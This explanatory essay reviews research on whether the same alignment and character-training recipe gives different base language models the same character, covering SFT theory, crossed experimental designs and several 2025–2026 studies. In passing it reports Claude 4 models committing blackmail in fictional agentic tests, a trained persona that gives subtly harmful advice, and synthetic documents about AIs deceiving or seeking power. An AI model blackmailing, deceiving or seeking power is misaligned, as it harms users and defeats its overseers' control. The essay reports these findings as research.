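# Does the same alignment training give different base models the same character?

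## What counts as the same recipe and the same character

Developers build a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude in two broad steps. First they train a neural network on trillions of words to predict the next piece of text. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any document but doesn't consistently answer questions, decline requests or keep to one voice. Then they turn the base model into an assistant by applying a recipe, which consists of the data, objectives, order of stages and settings used in this second step. The assistant's character is its stable pattern of refusals, manner, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and value priorities across situations.

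Developers replace their base models from time to time and reuse much of the recipe, but it isn't obvious that the new model will have the old character. One view is that the recipe determines the character, so training a new base model with an old recipe produces the same assistant with more ability. Another is that the base model keeps tendencies from pretraining, which the recipe only partly masks. A third is that the recipe determines the behavior it demonstrates and the base model determines the rest. Experiments can distinguish these views, but much of the apparent disagreement comes from researchers using "same recipe" and "same character" loosely.

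### From base model to assistant

Most companies keep their recipes private, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes its own. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the data and the checkpoints (saved copies of the model) for every stage of one family of assistants.

The team first pretrained the model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages, academic PDFs and code. Next came midtraining, a late phase of pretraining on selected documents, which used 100 billion tokens weighted toward maths, code and question answering. The team included worked instructions and written-out reasoning in this mix to prepare the model for later training. They completed the base model with a short run on long documents.

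Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trained the model to reproduce given responses to given prompts. The chat version, Olmo 3 Instruct, was trained on about 2.15 million prompts at this stage, roughly 110,000 of them from three safety datasets. Other companies' models served as teachers, meaning that they wrote many of the responses. For instance, answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 replaced those from older OpenAI models.

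The team then trained the model on about 260,000 pairs of better and worse responses using direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. For many pairs, they took the better response from a large Qwen model and the worse one from a tiny Qwen model. The better responses were longer, which taught models to ramble, so the team capped the length gap in the chat pairs at 100 tokens. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model produced its own answers and automatic checks or a judging model rewarded the good ones. Other recipes do their preference training during reinforcement learning instead, with a reward model that scores answers by how much people would prefer them. They usually add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting from its starting distribution.

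The scores after each stage give a rough idea of what that stage changes. On the team's safety tests, the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 89.5 after SFT, 89.9 after DPO and 87.6 at the end, so whatever it learned about declining requests was in place by the end of SFT. On AlpacaEval, where a judging model compares chat replies, it scored 21.8 after SFT, 43.3 after DPO and 40.9 at the end. The reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, started from the same 7B base model but trained on different data, and finished at 70.7 on safety, about 17 points below Instruct.

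Training stages follow a standard order. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers six open models, describes each stage as starting from the previous stage's checkpoint. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the same sequence for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token.

Some developers also use a constitution, a document describing the character they want. Anthropic uses one at several stages of training Claude, and has Claude use it to generate relevant conversations, responses and rankings of responses. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training first on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well, then SFT on responses that follow the constitution, then reinforcement learning. The documents read like ordinary pretraining text, with no user or assistant turns. *Stress-testing Alignment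 Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) calls the document stage alignment midtraining.

"Character training" usually refers to the part of the recipe aimed at personality, but its scope has shifted. *Character training*, an essay in the language-model newsletter Interconnects, gave an early definition that covered only the manner of a response, not its content. Lambert's textbook chapter *Crafting Model Character and Products* includes values. The wider definition is more useful because a refusal involves both content and manner.

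### Three meanings of "same recipe"

In the strictest sense, models get the same recipe when they all train on the same prompts and the same responses. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained models this way on two public instruction datasets in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. The model being trained has no influence on the data, so any difference between two trained models comes from the starting model or chance.

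In a looser sense, models get the same recipe if they go through the same procedure, even though each produces part of its own training data. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used one teacher for the preferred answers but took the rejected answers from the student. They then trained the student on 12,000 reflections and conversations with itself that it had generated. One Llama model with a "nonchalant" persona expanded its own name into "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI", a line that no Qwen model would have in its data. Self-written data could magnify a model's quirks. It could also correct them, because training a student against its own rejected answers moves it away from its particular faults, while fixed data can't adapt to each model.

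Anthropic's pipeline is of this kind, which makes it hard to say what "the same recipe" would be for two generations of Claude. Which model writes the data matters a lot. Kutasov and colleagues built a set of ethical-advice conversations and had Claude rewrite each response to fit the constitution as the last step. Without that step, the trained model misbehaved in 19 percent of test scenarios, compared with about 1 percent with it. Using a newer Claude for the rewriting would change the data even if the instructions stayed the same.

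In practice, developers mostly use "the same recipe" even more loosely, to mean the same target with settings retuned for each model. Ettinger and colleagues write that they must run multiple experiments to find the best settings "for a given base model". For the SFT stage of Olmo 3 Think, they tried four learning rates, put the candidates through informal "vibe tests", and merged two of the resulting checkpoints. They also changed the data before training the 32B model by removing responses in which the assistant identified itself as another company's model, a change that bears directly on persona. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports similar flexibility in the previous generation, where the team chose the 32B model's settings independently of the smaller models' and switched to a reinforcement learning algorithm that needed no reward model.

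Retuning the training settings for each base model hides differences between the models. A developer who keeps the run that feels right is steering each model toward the same character by hand, so a match at the end is partly a result of repeated tuning. Using the same settings for every model can exaggerate the differences, because a learning rate that suits one model may barely change another, which can then be mistaken for a base model that is hard to train.

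### Levels of "same character"

The weakest kind of sameness is equal average rates. Two assistants could each refuse 10 of 100 borderline requests without refusing any of the same ones. Their refusal rates would be identical, but a user who switched from one to the other would get a different outcome on 20 requests.

Comparing answers prompt by prompt reveals differences that averages hide. Itzhak and colleagues described each model by 32 average scores and again by 6,000 scores for single scenarios. Prompt-level agreement is a much harder standard to meet than agreement on averages, and a study that reports only averages hasn't tested it.

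Researchers can also compare how models rank values. Maiya and colleagues repeatedly had models choose which of two traits to adopt, then used the choices to rank about 150 traits. Rankings show a model's priorities, which refusal rates don't, but they don't show how strong each preference is. Two models can both rank honesty above kindness, while one follows that order nearly always and the other six times in ten.

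Models can also be compared by how they act in situations unlike their training data, which is what people usually care about when they ask whether a new model is "the same". Kutasov and colleagues trace the blackmail that Claude 4 models committed in fictional tests largely to safety training that was almost all chat. That training had been enough for models used for chat, but it did not carry over when the model was working as an agent with tools. Baines and colleagues give a clearer example, using a fictional shipping dispatcher. They trained two models on the same documents about a charter of fair-dealing rules, then fine-tuned them on data that differed in 2 percent of the examples. In chat, the two models discussed and endorsed the charter about equally. When following it cost money, one followed it 90 percent of the time and the other 13 percent.

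So a finding of sameness has to include the level at which the models were compared. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that post-training, meaning all training after the base model, removed most of the effect that different pretraining data had on measured personality traits such as narcissism. This is good evidence about personality test scores, but it doesn't show how the same models would act as agents.

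### Separating the recipe from the base

To find out how much each influence contributes, a researcher has to vary both. A crossed design trains each of several starting models on each of several datasets. Take base models A and B and datasets 1 and 2, train all four combinations, and count how many of 100 borderline requests each one refuses. With invented numbers, the three views predict:

| | Recipe decides: data 1 | Recipe decides: data 2 | Base decides: data 1 | Base decides: data 2 | They interact: data 1 | They interact: data 2 |
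|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base A | 80 | 40 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| Base B | 80 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 45 | 45 |

If only the recipe matters, changing the dataset changes the refusal count by 40 and changing the base model has no effect. If only the base model matters, the reverse is true. In the last pair of columns, model A refuses 40 more times with dataset 1 than with dataset 2, while model B refuses equally often with both. The interaction is the difference between these two effects: (80 − 40) − (45 − 45) = 40. The dataset's average effect across the two models is 20 refusals, which doesn't match its effect on either one.

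Both influences can also matter without interacting. Suppose A scores 80 and 60, and B scores 60 and 40. Each influence changes the score by 20, so anyone who knows three of the scores can work out the fourth. That would help a developer with a new base model. If the influences interact, the fourth score could be anything, and the only way to learn it is to train the model.

Interactions on this scale do occur, at least for abilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning recipe that greatly improved the reasoning of Qwen models but failed entirely on Llama models. The guide attributes the difference to Qwen's midtraining, which, unlike Llama's, had included plenty of worked reasoning for the recipe to build on.

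Itzhak and colleagues crossed two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, with two datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number. Cognitive biases aren't character, but the same two-by-two design can be used to study character. One limit, which they acknowledge in part, is that the base models differ in architecture and size as well as pretraining text, so the design can't separate the effects of these differences. Pretraining otherwise identical models on different corpora would isolate the effect of the text, but they judged that too costly.

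A study that trains several models on a single dataset tests only one recipe. It can show that the models differ, but not how large that difference is compared with the effect of changing the recipe.

### Differences between runs

Two training runs with the same model, data and settings still produce different results, because random numbers determine the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new weights. This is called seed variation, and it affects every cell of the table.

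Itzhak and colleagues trained each combination three times to measure how much the results varied with the random seed. Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on a knowledge test did. For some biases, one seed gave a score near zero and another gave a much higher one. A researcher who trained each model only once could have reported a chance difference as an effect of the base model.

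Suppose one model refuses 62 percent of borderline requests and another refuses 58 percent, and repeated runs of either have a standard deviation of 3 points. With one run of each, the standard error of the gap is about 4.2 points, larger than the gap itself. With three runs of each, it falls to about 2.4 points, so the gap is still weak evidence of a difference. If the standard deviation were only 1 point, the same gap over three runs of each would be nearly five standard errors and hard to dismiss. Interpreting the gap therefore requires an estimate of the variation between runs, and three seeds give only a rough one.

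The tests add further noise. Ettinger and colleagues ran their evaluations three times on each of 14 models and found a typical standard deviation of 0.2 points on a multiple-choice knowledge test and 1.2 on AlpacaEval. AlpacaEval, which judges chat responses, comes closest of their tests to measuring manner, and it was among the noisiest. The base model is also only one of the results its training could have produced. Two parallel midtraining runs for the 32B Olmo 3 ended at 66.8 and 65.4 on maths, and hardly anyone can afford to repeat a whole pretraining run to see how much its effects on character vary.

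### Starting models that are already assistants

Many studies that compare "base models" start from instruction-tuned releases, which have already been through a company's SFT, preference training and safety work. Maiya and colleagues used instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma for all their experiments. If a Llama and a Qwen still differ after identical further training, the experiment can't show whether the difference comes from pretraining or from what Meta and Alibaba each taught their assistants about refusing.

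Researchers sometimes do this because no base model is available. Alibaba, for example, never released one for Qwen 3 32B. Other experiments need skills that a base model lacks. Baines and colleagues began most of their work from true base checkpoints, but they needed reliable reasoning for reinforcement learning, so they midtrained a base model and added the resulting weight changes to Google's instruction-tuned version.

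The confound can make models look similar as easily as different. If two developers both trained their releases on answers from GPT models, the releases will resemble each other before the experiment starts, and researchers could wrongly credit the shared recipe for the resemblance. Measuring the starting models first helps. Starting from true base models helps more, but even a base model with no chat training may have been trained on instruction data, as Olmo 3's was during midtraining.

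## The view that the recipe decides the character

The theoretical case for the recipe deciding the character is that the starting model doesn't appear in the objective that SFT minimizes.

### Why the data could override the starting model

SFT makes the responses in a dataset more probable. For a prompt x with response y, the loss is −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to that response. Training lowers the average loss over the dataset, which is the sum of two terms:

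average loss = entropy of the responses + KL divergence of the model from the data

Entropy measures how much the dataset's responses to the same prompt vary, and training can't change it. KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution of responses is from the dataset's. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the loss is lowest when the model gives each response to a prompt exactly as often as it appears in the dataset.

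Suppose a dataset contains one borderline request many times, with a refusal in 70 percent of cases and help in the other 30. Model A starts out refusing 90 percent of the time and model B 10 percent, so their losses on this choice are 0.76 and 1.64. The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when a model refuses 70 percent of the time. With enough training, both models therefore end up refusing at that rate, wherever they started. Preference training with a KL penalty or DPO doesn't guarantee this, because the starting model is part of the objective.

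The argument assumes a model flexible enough to fit the data, and some evidence suggests that heavily trained base models are more flexible. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in pretraining on each of two datasets, Anthropic's HH conversations and the Alpaca instruction set. The longer the pretraining, the more the resulting chat behavior depended on which dataset was used. However, the paper measured this behavior with AlpacaEval win rates, which are a coarse guide to character.

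The argument also assumes that training continues until the loss reaches its minimum. Real runs stop well before that, usually after a few passes through the data, so the starting model can still matter for anything that appears there only rarely. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples plus 35 metaphors. Five of the metaphors were about the test topics, one each for time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. When the example used the image that the model already favored for that topic, such as a river for time, that image appeared in 48 to 92 percent of the metaphors the model later wrote about the topic. When the example compared the topic to food, the model didn't adopt the comparison for any topic. After training on a sentence that compared time to a sandwich, it still used a river in 48 percent of its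 metaphors about time.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify a tendency but can't introduce one. Their follow-up suggests a weaker conclusion, because the model did learn the implausible metaphor for time once the dataset contained five to seven copies of it. By comparison, Olmo 3's SFT data contains roughly 110,000 safety prompts. A recipe's main lessons probably override the base model's habits, but those habits are much more likely to persist when a competing trait appears in only two or three examples.

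A more direct test starts from base models that differ in a known way. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of a partly pretrained 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and trained each on another 500 million tokens of a different kind of text: general web pages, filtered web pages, writing about norms for AI, safety material, mathematics or synthetic educational text. They then gave all six the same SFT on 100,000 examples. Afterwards, the copies scored within about one point of each other on refusals, instruction following and ability. This fits the SFT argument, but the test was easy to pass because the copies shared their first 49 billion tokens and differed in only about 1 percent of their pretraining.

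The copies no longer matched after Lu and colleagues applied the same DPO to each, using a general preference dataset that undid some of the refusals learned in SFT. On harmful requests, refusal fell 32.2 points in the copy trained on web text and 24.0 points in the copy trained on safety text. Many different settings of a network's weights produce the same responses, and so the same SFT loss, but can react differently to later training. The SFT argument therefore applies only to a model's behavior at the end of SFT, not to the later stages of a recipe.

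It also doesn't extend to prompts unlike those in the dataset. Two models can both reach the minimum loss and still answer a new kind of question differently, because the loss doesn't depend on that question. To cover new situations, the recipe view must also assume that different models generalize from the same data in the same way. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) offers some support. It fine-tuned five instruction-tuned models from different families, including one with a different architecture (Falcon Mamba), to show personas such as an unsafe one. It then compared how often each persona appeared on prompts like the training data and on prompts unlike it. On a suitable scale, the two rates often lay along a straight line, so the first could be used to predict the second. Training only the earlier layers made the line steeper than training only the later ones, and the choice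 of layers is part of the recipe. For the recipe to decide the character, however, different models would have to follow the same line, not just each follow some line.

### One character, three models

Theory alone can't show whether ordinary amounts of training are enough, but Maiya and colleagues came close to testing this directly in their open character training experiments. They trained each of three instruction-tuned models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) into 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, sycophantic and "loving" assistants, one devoted to human flourishing, and one that gives subtly harmful advice.

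For each persona, the team wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements, such as "My conversational tone is calm, patient, and supportive" for the loving persona. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, received the constitution as an instruction and answered prompts in character. Some prompts came from a general collection, and others were chosen to bring out the persona, such as a request to design a workshop for prisoners who feel isolated. The team then used DPO to train the student to favor these answers over its own, written without seeing the constitution. Because the training data left out the constitution, the student learned to act in character without being told to.

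The last stage was SFT on the student's own reflections and conversations. Most were answers to ten prompts, including requests for a diary entry about its values and a letter to an older version of itself. The rest were ten-turn conversations between two copies of the model. The team used the same learning rate, batch size and DPO settings for all three models, so they didn't retune the training to bring each one closer to the target. They did, however, revise the constitutions after seeing early results. When they tried to produce the personas by adding a vector to the models' internal activations, they had to set its strength by hand for each model, at 0.7 for Llama, 4 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma.

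In the trait-choice test described earlier, the model answered a real user's message, and GLM 4.5 Air judged from the answer which trait the model had chosen. After 25,000 such trials, the team calculated an Elo rating for each of 144 traits. Elo is the system used in chess, in which a player gains more points for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. A high rating means that the model usually chose that trait over the alternatives.

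Before character training, the three models had noticeably different profiles. Qwen leaned toward methodical and formal, and Llama toward colloquial. Gemma was more excitable and enthusiastic, and on one version of the test its top trait was "anxious". The rank correlation between the models' trait lists (1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones) averaged 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. The ratings also spread out, meaning each model now chose some traits much more consistently and avoided others.

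The SFT argument doesn't explain all of this large convergence. The models became much more alike even though DPO compares each student with its own starting point and the team added a KL penalty, both of which should have helped keep the models different.

It is less clear how far the result extends beyond the loving persona, because Maiya and colleagues give the correlation for that persona alone. For the flourishing and misaligned personas, their appendix shows which traits rose and fell most in each model but doesn't compare the full rankings. The loving constitution may also be an unusually favorable case. The list of 144 traits includes "calm", "patient", "supportive", "gentle" and "loving", so the models were partly converging on words that the constitution had given them. A mathematical or impulsive persona is less related to most of the listed traits and might leave more of the original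 differences between the models in place.

The figure of 0.44 may also understate how similar the models were before training. Their ratings were bunched around the middle at that point, and each trait appeared only about 350 times in the 25,000 trials, so small errors could have reordered many of the traits. The same errors would have mattered less once training had spread the ratings out, so some of the rise could come from more reliable rankings. Measuring the same untrained model repeatedly would show how much.

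Using GLM 4.5 Air as both teacher and judge creates another difficulty. The students learned what "gentle" sounds like from GLM's gentle answers, and GLM may detect its own version of a trait more readily than a different one. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that model-based judging could make the results circular and suggest checking them with other judges and with people. Circularity is unlikely to account for the whole change, because the models also shifted in sensible directions on traits that oppose the constitution. Training on the loving and flourishing constitutions made them less arrogant, and training on the misaligned one made them more argumentative and less remorseful.

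Starting from instruction-tuned models could have made the three students' final characters either more or less alike. All three had already been trained as helpful assistants, but the new recipe also had to override each company's earlier character training.

Some differences between the models remained. In one test, the original model wrote the first answer in a conversation, and the trained model continued after the user said "Tell me more". A classifier then tried to identify the persona from the continuation. Its F1 score, which is 1 for perfect identification, was 0.95 for Llama and Gemma but 0.86 for Qwen. Before training on the self-written data, Qwen had also scored lowest, with 0.66 against 0.79 for Llama and 0.84 for Gemma. Lambert (2025), a co-author of the work, calls character "easy to imprint" in *Opening the black box of character training*, but adds that Qwen's built-in personality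 is more rigid and harder to edit out than Llama's or Gemma's.

The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the team trained a separate classifier for each model after noticing that the same persona came out differently in different models. That is a small but direct sign that a sarcastic Qwen and a sarcastic Llama sound slightly different, even if both are recognizably sarcastic.

### Opinions that follow the dataset

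Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) avoid two of these problems in *Value Drifts* by starting from true base models and using a crossed design. They trained Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion on each of two public datasets, using the same settings throughout. WildChat contains real conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, while Alpaca contains task-like instructions with answers from an older OpenAI model.

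The team tested the models on 550 questions about 11 contested topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. They sampled five answers to each question and had GPT-4o rate whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two authors checked 100 of these ratings and agreed with 92 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same rating as GPT-4o on 93 percent of 25,000 answers, so the results don't depend much on which of the two rates the answers.

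The datasets differ on these topics. The team retrieved the examples in each dataset that were most similar to the test questions. They classified 72.3 percent of the WildChat examples as neutral and 67 percent of the Alpaca examples as supportive. (An earlier version of the paper gave 62.8 and 61.9 percent.) Much of WildChat's neutrality comes from GPT-3.5 declining to give opinions. In a sample of the neutral examples, 62 percent were refusals.

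Training on WildChat made both families of models much more neutral, while training on Alpaca made them somewhat more supportive on most topics. The table shows the changes from the base model, in percentage points, for one model from each family.

| Topic | More neutral after WildChat: Llama 3 3B | More neutral after WildChat: Qwen 3 4B | More supportive after Alpaca: Llama 3 3B | More supportive after Alpaca: Qwen 3 4B |
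|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +73 | +58 | +15 | +14 |
| Economic and social policy | +66 | +59 | +3 | 0 |
| Death penalty | +48 | +44 | −7 | −8 |
| Religion | +46 | +38 | +9 | +12 |
| Immigration | +38 | +36 | +15 | +1 |
| Gender and LGBTQ+ rights | +30 | +17 | +23 | +18 |
| Average of all 11 topics | +41 | +34 | +8 | +7 |

The two models moved in much the same pattern across the 11 topics, and their shifts toward neutrality had a correlation of about 0.97. Both became less supportive of the death penalty, an exception to Alpaca's general effect. They differed most clearly on immigration, where Alpaca made Llama 15 points more supportive and Qwen only 1.

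These shifts measure change from the base model, so if Qwen started out more neutral than Llama, it could have moved less and still finished in the same place, as the recipe view predicts. The shifts still give an estimate of the data's effect, because each base model was trained on each dataset. Averaged over the 11 topics, training on WildChat instead of Alpaca made Llama 3 3B 38 points more neutral, and made both Qwen 3 4B and the larger Qwen 3 8B 32 points more neutral. The interaction, as defined in the earlier two-by-two table, is therefore about 6 points, which is small compared with the effect of the dataset.

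In an answer quoted in the paper, the Qwen base model said no when asked whether to stop immigration, and gave reasons. After training on WildChat, it replied that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions, and then listed arguments on both sides. Llama gave its own view on abortion before the training and nearly the same disclaimer as Qwen afterward. The two base models came from different companies, and both now answered like a third company's chatbot.

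Llama and Qwen also learned this quickly. On every topic, the neutral share was close to its peak by about 9 percent of the way through WildChat training. This weakens the objection that real training stops early, because a small fraction of an ordinary run seems to be enough for a behavior that the data demonstrates thousands of times.

Bhatia and colleagues then tested whether later preference training would change the opinions. They trained the WildChat version of Llama 3 3B on UltraFeedback, a widely used set of about 61,000 preference pairs, using PPO, DPO and SimPO. PPO is reinforcement learning against a reward model, and SimPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't compare the model with its starting point. Support for abortion rose by 5 points with PPO, 7 with DPO and 11 with SimPO. The team describes the effect of preference training as minimal, which is fair for abortion but somewhat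 understates the change for climate action, where support rose by 20 points with PPO and 27 with SimPO.

They attribute this to a small "value gap", meaning that the two responses in a typical pair take nearly the same position and differ in style or tone, so training on them does little to change opinions. To test the idea, they made 9,453 pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. When they marked the supportive answers as better, DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points in Llama 3 3B and by 56 in Qwen 3 4B. PPO left it almost unchanged in both, probably because its KL penalty held the models near their SFT starting point. Preference training can therefore change opinions a great deal when the paired responses take opposing positions and the training method allows a large change. The data and the method are both part of the recipe, and the two model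 families again responded almost identically.

These experiments cover a narrow part of character. A stance is a crude summary of an opinion. Opposing immigration for economic reasons gets the same label as opposing it for cultural reasons, so two models with matching stances could have quite different reasons for them. Most of the effect also concerns whether a model gives an opinion at all, which may be easier to teach than a particular set of priorities.

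Two model families are also a small sample. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025) trained ten base models on each of ten datasets of 1,000 examples, though it measured abilities, not character. The models tended to improve on the same tests, but which datasets helped depended heavily on the model. Some models gained from nearly every dataset, while others barely improved. Models from the same family responded most alike. If character behaves the same way, the close match between Llama and Qwen could be partly luck. But the datasets in *Value Drifts* were far larger, at about 47,000 examples for Alpaca and 256,000 for WildChat, and larger datasets should reduce the starting model's influence.

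### Similar personalities at different companies

None of the models in the two character experiments had more than 8 billion parameters. Researchers outside the large companies can't repeat those experiments on the strongest models, but they can compare the finished products. *Same Voice, Different Lab* (Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo, 2026) used the trait-choice test from open character training on nine models from nine developers, including GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. It kept the same 144 traits and ran about 10,000 trials per model.

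The personalities were very similar. The rank correlation averaged 0.763 across the 36 pairs of models, and even the least similar pair, Qwen 3 and Trinity-Mini, had a correlation of 0.636. That is well above the 0.44 that Maiya and colleagues found among their three small models before character training, although differences in the prompts and the number of trials make the comparison rough. In all nine models, traits such as systematic and analytical ranked high, and foolish and sycophantic were among the 15 lowest. The rankings differed most for traits in the middle of the list, such as poetic, contemplative and playful.

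On the recipe view, the resemblance between different companies' assistants comes from their training recipes. The companies want similar assistants, so they write similar targets, and their different base models end up with similar characters. They may also import some of each other's manner by training on answers from rival models, as the Olmo 3 team did.

The resemblance could also come from the base models, which learn from overlapping web text. Krishna and colleagues call the convergence "quite overdetermined" and list similar pretraining data, overlapping pools of annotators and similar safety constraints among the causes. Fortier and colleagues found that base models with no assistant training already produce the same few metaphors when prompted in the right way.

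*The One-Word Census* (2026) found something similar on a larger scale by comparing the one-word answers of 105 models in 96 categories. SFT increased a model's agreement with the others more than any other training stage. In OLMo 3.1 32B, it raised the share of answers that matched the most common one from 23 to 54 percent, though part of the increase came from the model learning to answer questions at all. But when the researchers had base models rank the popular answers in each category, the most common answer overall came first in 56 to 68 percent of categories, compared with 17 percent by chance. This means that in many cases SFT strengthened a preference the base model already had. Word choices are very different from value priorities, but the same process could operate on character, and the resulting similarity between different companies' assistants would not come from their recipes.

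The choice of judge could also add to the measured similarity. Krishna and colleagues used GLM 4.5 Air, like the earlier study, and left out GLM's own chat models because judges tend to favor their own output. This doesn't remove biases that affect every model's answers. If GLM generally labels answers "structured" more readily than "poetic", all nine models will get more similar rankings than they should.

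One comparison in the study comes closer to separating the base from the recipe. Krishna and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that they think very likely shares a base model with GPT-5.1. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, "poetic" fell from 29th place to 124th and "patient" rose from 79th to 17th. Their overall correlation was 0.831, lower than the 0.906 between GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. If the two OpenAI models do share a base, then two models with the same base and different later training were less alike than two models from rival companies, as the recipe view predicts. But OpenAI hasn't confirmed the shared base. GPT-4o is also more than a year older than the other two models, so industry-wide changes in what companies wanted from an assistant could have produced the same pattern.

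## The view that the pretrained base keeps its own tendencies

The rival view is that pretraining leaves a model with tendencies that later training can weaken or hide but can't remove, because later training uses so much less data. Olmo 3, for example, had trillions of tokens of pretraining but only about 2 million SFT prompts.

These tendencies may not show in the base model's own answers. Itzhak and colleagues distinguish a latent bias, which a model acquires in pretraining, from the observed bias that appears after fine-tuning. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues use a similar idea, the "alignment prior". This is the range of good and bad behavior that a base model draws on when a prompt tells it to act as a particular character, such as an AI assistant.

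### Two base models, two datasets

Itzhak and colleagues call their crossed design cross-tuning. They chose OLMo-7B and T5-11B because the public assistants built on them had moved in opposite directions on some cognitive biases. One was belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable rather than whether the conclusion follows. On a scale from −1 to 1, both base models scored close to zero. After their original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. The two assistants differed in both pretraining and fine-tuning data, so only a crossed design could show which caused the split.

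Each score compares answers to two versions of a question. In the neutral version of an anchoring test, a quality manager decides how much testing equipment to assign to a new protocol. The other version adds an opening question about whether the manager intends to assign more than 74 percent. A model that gives a higher figure after seeing this irrelevant number gets a positive score.

The team then treated each model's full set of scores as a point in space and checked which models lay close together. They used several measures, including the silhouette score, which compares a model's distance from its own group with that from the other group. It is 1 for tight, well-separated groups and about 0 for groups that overlap. They also ran K-means, an algorithm that finds groups without using information about how the models were made.

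| How the models are grouped | OLMo and T5, 32 average scores | OLMo and T5, 6,000 scenario scores | Llama 2 and Mistral, scenario scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| By dataset | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| By K-means | 0.104 | 0.052 | 0.089 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

Grouping the models by base beat grouping them by dataset every time. On the scenario scores, K-means clustering also sorted the OLMo and T5 models by base with two exceptions. The dataset had some effect too, since grouping by dataset did better than chance on those scores.

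Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining. The ranking supports this conclusion, but silhouette scores of 0.1 or less mean that even the best groups overlap heavily. With the published scores averaged over the three seeds, switching the base model changed a bias score by about 0.10 on average, and switching the dataset changed it by about 0.07. Random variation between seeds alone would produce changes of roughly 0.05.

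Individual biases also differed widely, which the averages don't show. The framing effect, in which the wording of a choice changes the answer, clearly depended on the base model. OLMo scored 0.52 after training on Tulu-2 and 0.47 after Flan, while T5 scored 0.13 and 0.11. Belief bias also depended on the base model, and was negative in OLMo and positive in T5 with either dataset. Negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news too much weight, seemed to depend on the dataset. The two models scored −0.20 and −0.19 after Tulu-2, but 0.28 and 0.09 after Flan.

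The negativity result could be due to chance, because the scores varied so much between seeds. For status quo bias, three runs of OLMo on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. The standard deviation between seeds was typically about 0.10, as large as many of the bias scores.

The check on Llama 2 and Mistral partly addresses the differences in size and architecture between OLMo and T5, because Llama 2 and Mistral have about 7 billion parameters each and are much more alike in design. Itzhak and colleagues took six public models that other groups had built from Llama 2 and Mistral, using either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. These models grouped by base model about as well as the main set did. However, the sample is small, and the groups used different training settings.

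A more serious problem is that the main experiment used gentle fine-tuning. To save money, the team trained low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Both choices could limit how much the data changes a model. On MMLU, a knowledge test, the adapters recovered at least 85 percent of the gain from full fine-tuning, but they reproduced the biases less well. The original Flan-T5, which had full fine-tuning, scored 0.50 on belief bias and 0.90 on in-group bias, while the adapter versions averaged 0.10 and 0.19. More thorough training on Flan may produce much stronger biases, in which case cross-tuning understates the dataset's influence. However, the Llama 2 and Mistral models had full fine-tuning and still grouped by base model, so gentle fine-tuning probably doesn't explain the whole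 result.

Cognitive biases also aren't values, and Tulu-2 and Flan didn't target biases such as anchoring. They teach models to follow instructions, whereas the data in the experiments by Bhatia and colleagues directly demonstrated how to handle contested topics. Heavier training may remove even cognitive biases. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compares models with people in psychology experiments and finds that post-training moves models away from human behavior, with a larger shift in newer generations. It suggests that base models pick up human heuristics and biases from text, and that training for correct reasoning then overwrites them. Itzhak and colleagues tested only SFT on older models, so their result may not apply to current training methods.

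### Changing only the pretraining text

Tice and colleagues ran the kind of experiment that Itzhak and colleagues had judged too costly, varying only the pretraining text. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters and cost about $35,000 each. Every model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The main comparison has four versions:

- an unfiltered model, trained on ordinary data
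- a filtered model, trained on data from which the team had removed most discussion of AI
- a "misalignment" model, trained on ordinary data plus synthetic documents about AIs that deceive people, seek power or otherwise act against their developers' wishes
- an "alignment" model, trained on ordinary data plus synthetic documents about AIs that face similar temptations and behave well

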